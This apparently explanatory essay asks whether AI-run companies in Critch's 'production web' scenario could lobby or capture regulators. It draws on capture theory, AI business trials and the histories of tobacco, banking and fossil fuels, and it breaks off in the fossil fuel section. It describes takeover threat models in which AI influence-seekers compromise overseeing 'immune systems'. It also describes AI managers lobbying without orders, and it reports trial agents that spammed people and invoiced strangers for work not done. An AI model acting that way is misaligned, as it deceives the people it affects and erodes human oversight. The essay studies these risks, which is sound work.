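# Could companies run by AI out-lobby people? Lobbying and regulatory capture in the production web scenario

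## What is the production web, and where does lobbying come into it?

The production web is a scenario in which people lose control of the economy to AI, although no single person or machine set out to take control. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in 2021. The name refers to a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need human input. In an automated company, AI makes almost all the decisions and does almost all the work, whoever legally owns it. In Critch's scenario, these companies first make people richer and then gradually stop serving them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they cannot shut the companies down.

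Governments can fine companies, break them up, withdraw their licences and, as a last resort, send the police. One proposed explanation for why they might not do so in the production web scenario is that the companies, or the people who profit from them, would win over the officials who could act. Lobbying means trying to influence what lawmakers or regulators decide, by argument, information, access or pressure. Much of it is legal and some of it is useful, since officials need to know how an industry works before they write rules for it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator routinely serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, who introduced the theory in 1971, wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by James Kwak in ProMarket).

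Stigler was writing about companies run by people, and nearly all the evidence on lobbying comes from such companies. How much of this applies to companies with hardly any people depends on who wants the lobbying done.

### The 2021 story

Critch wrote several versions of the story. The main one, version 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), starts with office software. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into "management assistants", programs that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can automate most of their own jobs by letting the software direct their staff and resolve some conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces the chief executive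 at some firms. Firms that hold back fall behind, which pressures all the others to automate further.

Next, highly automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than companies that wait for people. A small economy of mostly automated companies forms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, goods are cheap and plentiful, and software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of the companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

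Loosely speaking, each company aims to maximise production in its sector, but its true objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early in the software boom. The companies also find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies.

Governments appear only briefly in the scenario, at this point. They struggle to keep track of how the companies produce so much so cheaply, and auditors have no paper trail to follow because there are no payments in ordinary money. Courts are little help either, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which is roughly a test of whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off. Consumers in the scenario are doing very well. Even the companies' board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

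People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to meeting basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer need to appease anybody, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, dwindle until humans die out.

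### A process that continues whoever carries it out

Critch was mainly interested in the kind of process the story illustrates, which he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. He adds that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

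In the production web, a firm that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to firms that do not, so competition pushes the economy back towards automation. Critch tests this idea by changing the details of the story. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. In version 1c, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and governments resist more, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend, what they are trying to achieve and how society will benefit. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must loosen theirs too or lose significance.

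Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies may not be enough to prevent the outcome, and that it may be easier to change the structure the companies operate in, for instance by reducing competitive pressure. He does not think all such processes are bad. He endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulatory solutions, which might help rules keep pace with technology.

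New variants of a story with the same ending are easy to write, though, and they do not show that real governments would fail in each one. The process is robust only if some way of getting past governments is open whenever the others are closed.

### The gap that lobbying might fill

Version 1a contains no lobbying. Its regulators fall behind without being won over, and Critch says explicitly that it does not matter how or when governments fall behind, so long as they eventually do. The other versions come a little closer to lobbying. In 1c, countries loosen their rules to compete with each other, which requires no lobbyists. In 1d, the companies' gifts to homeowners serve to deter "regulatory opposition".

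Even if regulators cannot understand a company's accounts, the law can require accounts that they can understand, and can close companies that fail to provide them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, cites the precedent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which holds grocery stores and pharmacies to strict requirements for legible records. The production web story does not explain why nobody would impose such requirements on the production web while there was still time. Regulatory capture is one possible explanation. Officials might have the power to demand legible records but not use it, because the companies or their allies had persuaded them that the rule was unnecessary or too expensive.

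Critch and Russell come close to saying this. Before retelling the production web story, they observe that people built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because of "patterns of regulatory interference" by oil companies. They say the same was true of tobacco for many years. They argue that an unchecked "AI industry" could behave similarly and much faster. This is an analogy with industries run by people, and they do not explain how the interference would work once people no longer ran the industry.

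*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), another well-known account of how AI could go wrong, explicitly includes regulatory capture. It argues that machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure over short periods, which makes it better suited to persuading a voter than to helping the voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want. Societies therefore rely on measurable proxies, such as profit for the value a company delivers to its customers. Christiano expects profit to track that value at first but to diverge from it as optimisation gets more powerful, until the pursuit of profit mostly means "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".

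Christiano lists regulatory capture there as one item among several and does not describe how it would happen, but his general argument suggests a way. A system that tries enormous numbers of ways to raise profit will probably find that some of those that work involve influencing regulators. People would respond by improving the proxies and adding restrictions, and he thinks this would work until the job became too complex for human reasoning. In his account, the early stages of the loss of control would look familiar, much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, and sensible people would disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

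Christiano is describing what would happen if people fail to achieve intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. In the comments under the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The most developed argument about political influence comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies and states serve people reasonably well today largely because both depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this dependence fades as AI takes over the work. They describe a loop in which companies gain by replacing people with AI, which gives them more money and a motive to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement. Favourable policy then makes the companies richer, so they have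 more to spend on influencing policy and opinion. The channels they list include lobbying, campaign donations and corruption. They add that politicians may look after a rich industry without any effort from the companies, because their constituents' prosperity depends on it.

Whether such a loop grows without limit depends on its strength, which Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate. Suppose that each unit of economic power secures policy that adds another *g* units. The total after many rounds is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which levels off at 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. With *g* at 0.2, the companies end up 25 per cent stronger than they would have been, which is harmful but survivable. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing unless something outside the loop stops it. Rival industries, hostile voters and officials who resist lobbying all push *g* down. Cheap AI lobbying might push it up,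 unless the companies' opponents have it too.

### Three versions of the worry

These writers' concerns differ. "AI companies capture the regulators" can mean at least three things, depending on who wants the lobbying done.

In *owner-directed lobbying*, the most ordinary case, a company's owners tell its AI to lobby for them, and it does. The AI is intent-aligned, so any harm comes from what the owners want. Evidence from companies run by people applies best to this case, because the motives and targets stay the same, although lobbying costs less and there is more of it.

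In *unchecked lobbying*, nobody orders the AI managers to lobby. The board asks for profit, the managers find that influencing a regulator raises it, and nobody looks closely at how they did it. This version is closest to Christiano's line about capturing regulators. It also fits Critch and Russell's retelling, in which the companies learn their objectives by emulating human business leaders. Those leaders lobby, so a system trained to imitate them could learn to lobby without anyone intending it. Evidence from human companies is a fair guide to what such managers would ask for, since the same rule changes would be profitable. It is a worse guide to how far they would go, because a human employee can refuse, talk to a journalist or worry about prison, and an AI manager may have no equivalent restraints.

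A small real case gives some idea of the problem, although it involved no regulators. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and spammed them. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, only to make money. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and most were inactive for the majority of that time.

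Another possibility is *lobbying for ends that no human holds*, which belongs to the second half of Christiano's post. Training selects systems that score well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would score well because good scores are a way to get influence. Christiano suggests that such a system would make itself useful early on, perhaps by earning money for its owners or by offering reasonable policy recommendations so that people consulted it more widely. He calls the efforts to suppress such systems "immune systems", and warns that an influence-seeker able to outthink them could compromise them. If the immune system is a regulator, compromising it would be regulatory capture with an aim other than profit. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. The history of lobbying can show where officials are weak, but we can't use it to predict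 what such a system would want or how much would satisfy it.

Solving intent alignment would deal with this last danger. It would probably also reduce unchecked lobbying, since a manager that tried to do what its board wanted would have reason to ask before doing something the board might hate. This might not hold if the board preferred not to know. Intent alignment wouldn't reduce owner-directed lobbying, and would make it more reliable. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because the pressure comes from the incentives on companies and states. The official being lobbied may not be able to tell the three kinds of lobbying apart, because a well-argued brief looks the same whoever wanted it written.

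### AI-run companies in late 2026

Nothing like a production web existed by late 2026. The companies that AI ran were tiny, most of them lost money, and people still controlled the important decisions. In a test that started on 30 November, the research company Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, three leading models, set up five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business without making a sale. One business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and many human start-ups would look no better. Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs'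 *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average.

Longer trials with real customers have gone unevenly. Andon Labs also put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that Mona had hired staff, opened accounts with wholesalers, obtained permits for outdoor seating and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Applying for permits is a modest example of an AI manager dealing with public officials, but it is far from lobbying. The café was still unprofitable in November. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*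 (Tuutti, 2026).

The best commercial result came from the start-up Skyfall AI, whose system Steve-001 runs three small digital businesses that the company bought. One had more than doubled its monthly revenue, one was about 3 per cent below its level at purchase and the third was too new to judge, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Skyfall AI says that software checks each action against rules, including the owner's, and then either runs it, runs it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger for review. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco had a similar human check when its AI manager recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First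 Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). By then the manager had lost track of the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

Businesses this small have no money to spend on politics. But owner-directed lobbying can start before they grow, because any profitable company can hand its lobbying to an AI while people keep running everything else.

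## How does an industry capture the officials who regulate it?

When officials write a rule for an industry, the industry has an advantage over the public because it has far fewer members and each has far more at stake. The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises his argument, voters whose interests are small and scattered won't make enough effort to compete with a regulated industry.

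Suppose a proposed rule would bring five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million people $10 each. The public would lose $1 billion, twice what the companies would gain. If a lobbyist can raise the rule's chances of being adopted by one percentage point, that is worth $1 million to each company, so any one of them would pay nearly that much for the lobbyist even if the other four paid nothing. If a citizen's letter lowers the rule's chances by one in a million, it is worth $1,000 to the public as a whole but only a thousandth of a cent to the person who writes it. Some people will write anyway, out of anger or principle, but most will never find out that the rule exists.

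This argument doesn't require people to run the five companies, so it should also hold for automated ones. The number of companies matters, though, because in a production web of thousands of small firms, each would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbyist. But the companies in Critch's story negotiate quickly and cheaply, which would help them split the bill. Wansley (2015) adds that wealthy groups can afford more influence, and that groups that repeatedly deal with officials build up knowledge and relationships and can accept losses now for gains later.

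Stigler's 1971 theory described what industries do with these advantages. Because the state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, he called it "a potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). He thought industries mainly used this resource to keep competitors out. For example, he said the federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent.

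Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. His theory also went further than his evidence. At a conference for the article's fiftieth anniversary, excerpted in Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* (2021), Cary Coglianese noted that Stigler himself claimed only "a modicum of evidence". Jennifer Nou suggested reading the article as a narrow theory, perhaps limited to price controls and barriers to entry in established markets. The companies in the production web story would have little need for such barriers and would instead want officials to leave them alone.

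Sam Peltzman, a student of Stigler's, produced a less absolute version in 1976. In his model, a politician who controls an industry's price wants support from producers, who like profit, and from voters, who dislike high prices. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every customer. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, cutting the monopolist's markup by a tenth reduces its profit by only a hundredth. So a politician who cares about voters at all will not give the industry everything it wants. Peltzman still expects the industry to have a say every time, and said at the same conference that "the organized and informed group will always include the industry".

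Automated companies would change this balance in ways that partly offset each other. An ordinary industry gets political influence from its workers' votes as well as its money. An automated company would have hardly any workers, although the people who live off its profits might vote in its favor. It would also have political rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, health care providers, financial firms and media companies. Several of these groups already lobby effectively, but their opposition might fade as their own industries automated.

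### Money and jobs after office

Olson, Stigler and Peltzman explain which groups will try hardest to influence regulators, but say less about how they do it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the methods used in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staffers, academics and think-tank staff, mostly in the United States, and none of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in nine, and status and the media in seven each. The sample was small and not random, and no government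 in the US, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The counts indicate which methods these experts had noticed, which may differ from the methods that work.

Only four experts named donations and gifts as important. Donations usually work because politicians need money to win elections and avoid offending people who provide it. Money can also work as a threat. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation from the industry. A threat may work before anyone spends anything. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose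 AI.

Capture through money requires a human politician who wants to keep the job, but it doesn't require a human on the industry's side. AI leaves this mechanism largely unchanged, though it might increase the sums, since a company that pays almost no wages could have more to spend.

The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it oversees, depends heavily on human jobs, by contrast. An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to annoy it now, and a company that hires a former official gets someone who knows both the rules and the people who write them. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former high-level French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In another case, a top aide to Chuck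 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case proves that a job changed a decision, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI policy.

An automated company has few jobs to offer. It could still give a former official a seat on its board, or hire a lobbying firm full of former officials, but a well-paid post with no work attached looks a lot like a bribe. So AI would probably make it harder for companies to influence officials with the prospect of a future job. The main reason to doubt this is that officials might want the remaining good jobs more if AI made them scarce everywhere.

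### Information

Wagner (2010), a law professor at the University of Texas, described information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Information capture means gaining control of a rulemaking by supplying more material than others can process, and it works even on officials who are determined to resist it. Wagner started from pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where the issues are technical and the companies know far more about them than anyone else.

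US agencies make most rules by notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and must consider them. Nobody limits how much a company can send an agency or charges it for the time officials spend reading, whereas appeal courts limit the length of briefs. Court rulings also encourage companies to send too much. A company can therefore submit long technical comments, follow them with meetings, memos and phone calls, petition the agency to reconsider the final rule and then threaten to sue.

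Groups that represent the public have to read all this to keep up. As the material grows, taking part costs them more, and the dispute gets harder to explain to their donors. Some drop out even though the company hasn't convinced them. The agency is left with a lopsided record, and most of the threats to sue it come from industry. Its staff will probably give in on some points, though perhaps not all. Wagner thinks that staff who are short of time may even be relieved when the industry drafts the text.

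This channel doesn't need a human on the industry's side at any step, and AI should strengthen it more than any other. An expert might spend an hour writing a page that an official reads in five minutes. If AI writes the page in seconds, almost all the work shifts to the official. Companies would have less of an advantage if agencies and public interest groups could read documents with as little effort as companies needed to write them.

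*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of information capture in AI policy. The study counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments sent to US agencies in 40 proceedings on AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

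I would not take this as strong evidence against Wagner, though.

Comparing comments of the same length leaves out volume, which is Wagner's concern. Tran and colleagues also removed reports attached to comments, and they included proceedings that led only to guidance or reports, where a company has less reason to threaten a lawsuit. They did find that trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so a company can leave its most heavily sourced legal arguments to its association.

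In Wei and colleagues' interviews, only one expert mentioned flooding officials with material, while nine described companies managing what officials could learn, mostly by withholding information. One example was OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. An automated company could withhold more because it would have fewer employees who might leak information.

The most common answer is agenda-setting, or influencing which questions officials consider. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the US lose its race with China, or presented safety and innovation as opposites. They also steered discussions towards engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared debating those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. AI would help companies set the agenda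 too, since much of the work is producing plausible arguments and figures.

Information from industry is often useful, however. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", especially in AI, where companies have most of the expertise. But the useful information comes together with self-serving arguments. The same interviewee recalled a hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. Regulators of automated companies would depend on such help even more, because perhaps nobody outside the companies would understand how they worked.

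### Shared outlook and status

Officials can also come to favour an industry because they admire it or know its people. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture, and Engstrom (2013) describes the result as a "creeping colonization of ideas". Kwak developed the concept to explain why bank regulators before the 2008 crisis seemed to believe sincerely that deregulation was good for the public. In a 2013 essay that ProMarket quotes, he argued that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, or people they know socially.

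Kwak expects cultural capture where an industry is very technical and where people see it as good or as the future. AI meets both conditions. Seven of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about the influence of status. They described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date, and politicians who wanted to be close to a "cool tech CEO". None of them thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had with finance.

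Friendship and group loyalty need a human on the industry's side. An official won't have been to school with an AI manager or know it socially, so these parts of cultural capture would weaken unless the company hired people to be its public face. Officials might defer more to the industry's expertise, though, if its AI systems had often been right about technical questions. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

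Companies also work through people officials already trust. They fund university laboratories and provide the computing power that AI research needs. They can support researchers who already agree with them, so they don't have to change anyone's mind. Kwak describes a related practice called "idea laundering," in which a bank sends Congress a report under a respected think tank's name instead of its own. An automated company could pay for this as easily as any other, so AI makes little difference to how this works.

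### When influence counts as capture

Influence alone is not capture, and neither is a rule that happens to suit an industry. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to dispute
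- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Someone alleging capture in the case of the rule that benefits five companies could define the public interest as total gains minus total losses. Adopting the rule would make society $500 million worse off, so it would count as a shift away from the public interest. The accuser would still need evidence, such as internal memos and records of meetings, that the companies knowingly pushed for the rule and that their efforts made a difference.

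The last requirement excludes many popular examples. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad regulator, because it would come to take the "railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that Olney expected it. Benefits to an industry aren't proof either. Peltzman notes that large firms can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe more easily than small ones can, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), but a safety rule can have that effect even if no one has captured the regulator.

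Defining the public interest is the hardest part. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could start from the laws Congress has passed and ask whether an industry has moved policy away from the purpose of those laws. This works poorly for AI where no such law exists. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees agreed much less on the other goals.

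Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which had been Stigler's concern. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". If an industry wants to avoid rules, passing fewer of them may help it, which complicates the advice that some writers draw from Stigler. Dickinson, for instance, argues that large technology companies will shape any new rules to their own advantage, so legislators should mostly rely on existing general law. Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree, and that a partly captured regulator can still be better than none.

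A more recent study counts far more capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 instances. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The instances are good evidence of what companies and their allies say and do, but they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company can claim that regulation stifles innovation without changing any policy, and the claim is sometimes true.

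Automated companies would make intent harder to establish. In unchecked lobbying, where AI managers influence a regulator without orders, no person intends the result. Wagner's information capture already has this problem, since she holds that it can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency. Courts and scholars would have to decide whether an AI manager's plan counts as the company's intent. If it does, evidence of intent might sometimes be easier to find than it is now, because AI managers may leave written records of plans that human executives would have discussed in person.

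## What did tobacco, banks and fossil fuel companies gain by influencing government?

The tobacco industry has left the fullest record of its intentions, because lawsuits and whistleblowers made millions of pages of its internal documents public. For banks and fossil fuel companies, researchers have had to rely mostly on lobbying reports, loan records and share prices. All three industries wanted governments to leave a profitable business alone, and each succeeded for years.

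### Tobacco

By 1950 medical journals had published solid evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The cigarette companies wanted smokers to keep smoking and governments not to intervene. In January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in hundreds of American newspapers. In it they said that nobody had proved cigarettes cause lung cancer, promised to put people's health above every other business consideration, and announced an industry-funded research committee.

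The plan owed a lot to John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies' chief executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, and that they could use it to create doubt. Their committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for studies and publicised the views of sceptics. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that the companies also hid what they knew about nicotine addiction and set up an international programme of scientific consultants to influence opinion on secondhand smoke.

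Doubt about the science helped the tobacco companies delay regulation without having to win the argument. Officials who think the science is unsettled have a respectable reason to wait for more research, and an industry can keep funding more. In 1965 Congress passed a law that put a mild warning on cigarette packets but stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. Congress later left tobacco out of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Doubt wasn't the only reason, since members from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions in Congress.

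Tobacco companies also volunteered for weak rules. A 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels did not work. It promoted them anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The companies ran "youth smoking prevention" programmes, often in partnership with governments, for similar reasons. Researchers later found that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among young people.

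These tactics began to fail once outsiders could read the companies' internal files. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted documents for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, smuggled out thousands of pages. Researchers published the first studies of the industry's internal documents in 1995. State governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and their lawyers obtained far more documents. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies.

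In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had broken the racketeering law, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. She found that they had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise" and would probably carry on with it. She barred them from re-creating the dissolved bodies in another form and ordered them to publish statements correcting what they had told the public. Their appeals delayed the first statements until late 2017. The companies also kept their access to experts after the ruling. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, let them make presentations as it prepared a 2012 report on how to test supposedly safer tobacco products. They promoted ideas similar to those they had put to an earlier panel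 in 2001.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress did so in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement. The 2009 law barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright, and Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law. Smaller rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Stigler would have expected a large firm to want this kind of benefit from regulation. Congress did restrict cigarettes during those 55 years, banning advertising on television and radio from 1971, and the share of American adults who smoked roughly halved between 1965 and 2009.

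Automated companies could copy most of this strategy, since it required far more money and patience than staff. They would still have to find respected scientists willing to lend their names, at least while officials trust a known professor more than a machine-written study.

### Banks and mortgage lenders

During the 1990s American banks lobbied Congress, largely successfully, to loosen rules from the 1930s and leave newer products unregulated. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed one group to own a commercial bank, an investment bank and an insurer. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 kept most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event) outside regulators' authority. Economists still disagree about how much either law contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, but there is better evidence about the effect of mortgage rules.

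In *A Fistful of Dollars*, International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) tested whether lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules lent differently from those that did not. Their loan records covered almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas and around 90 per cent of US mortgage lending. They matched about 250 firms that lobbied to these lenders and read the lobbying reports to see which bills each firm had targeted. Between 1999 and 2006, the matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars on lobbying about mortgage lending and securities.

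The lobbying lenders took more risks. The average mortgage in the data was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and theirs were about 0.15 (8 per cent) higher than those of other lenders in the same area and year. Their lending grew faster, as did the proportion of loans they sold to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in places where lobbying lenders had expanded more. Where that growth was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between two cities, the delinquency rate was almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

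Lenders that lobbied also benefited from the rescue. When the government announced its bailout programme in October 2008, their shares gained 27 per cent, adjusted for the market's movement. Sixteen of the twenty lenders that had spent most on lobbying received bailout money. The link between lobbying and benefiting from the rescue remained when Igan and colleagues controlled for size, which could have explained it because big lenders lobby more and governments rescue big lenders.

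None of this proves that lobbying caused the risky loans. Igan and colleagues warn against that conclusion because reckless lenders may simply have had the most reason to lobby. They do rule out some other explanations. Lenders that lobbied on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, did not make riskier mortgages, so a general tendency to lobby doesn't explain the link. When individual states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied most in Washington tightened their terms more than others did, which suggests that more of their lending was the kind those laws restricted.

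Two findings count against the possibility that the lenders lobbied Congress because they honestly believed the loans were safe. The gap between lobbying lenders and the rest widened in 2005–07, when the housing market was already showing signs of trouble. The lobbying lenders also sold a growing share of their loans, and they would have kept more if they had trusted them.

The effect of the lobbying is harder to establish. Igan and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the bills that would have tightened the rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law, while two important bills that encouraged looser lending did. In one case, Citigroup spent $3 million in six months lobbying against a 2001 bill on predatory lending and on related issues, and the bill failed. But about 95 per cent of all bills introduced in Congress fail to become law, so the failure rate would probably have been similar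 if no bank had lobbied.

Igan and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of loose rules from those of favours to particular firms, such as gentler supervision or the hope of a rescue. They took the lenders that were already the riskiest in 1999 and compared those that lobbied with those that didn't. Loose rules help both groups equally, so any difference should come from favours. The loan-to-income ratio was 0.14 higher for the lenders that lobbied. Among lenders that did not lobby, the ratio was 0.16 higher for the riskiest than for the rest, which Igan and colleagues attribute to loose rules. The second figure is less reliable, because risky lenders would probably have made larger loans relative to income in a housing boom whatever the rules were.

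The crisis quickly ended the industry's run of success. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened regulation across finance. But the act left nearly 400 rules for agencies to write, and the banks shifted their lobbying to the agencies. One of these rules was the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the agencies' logs of meetings about the rule and found that most were with banks, their trade groups and their lawyers, and few were with consumer and labour groups. Members of the public sent thousands of comments, but most were copies of a form letter, while the industry's comments were long and technical. This closely resembles what Wagner calls information capture. The agencies took until December 2013 to finish the rule. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces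 the strictest oversight, from $50 billion to $250 billion.

An automated lender that pursued profit would have the same reasons to want loose rules, though one of them might be weaker. Igan and colleagues consider the possibility that managers chased short-term gains and left others to deal with the losses. An AI manager would have no bonus to collect before the loans went bad, but if its training rewarded quarterly profit, it would still chase short-term gains.

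### Fossil fuels

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits for what they emitted. The cap was meant to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. The bill failed in the Senate in 2010, and no comparable bill has come as close to becoming law since.

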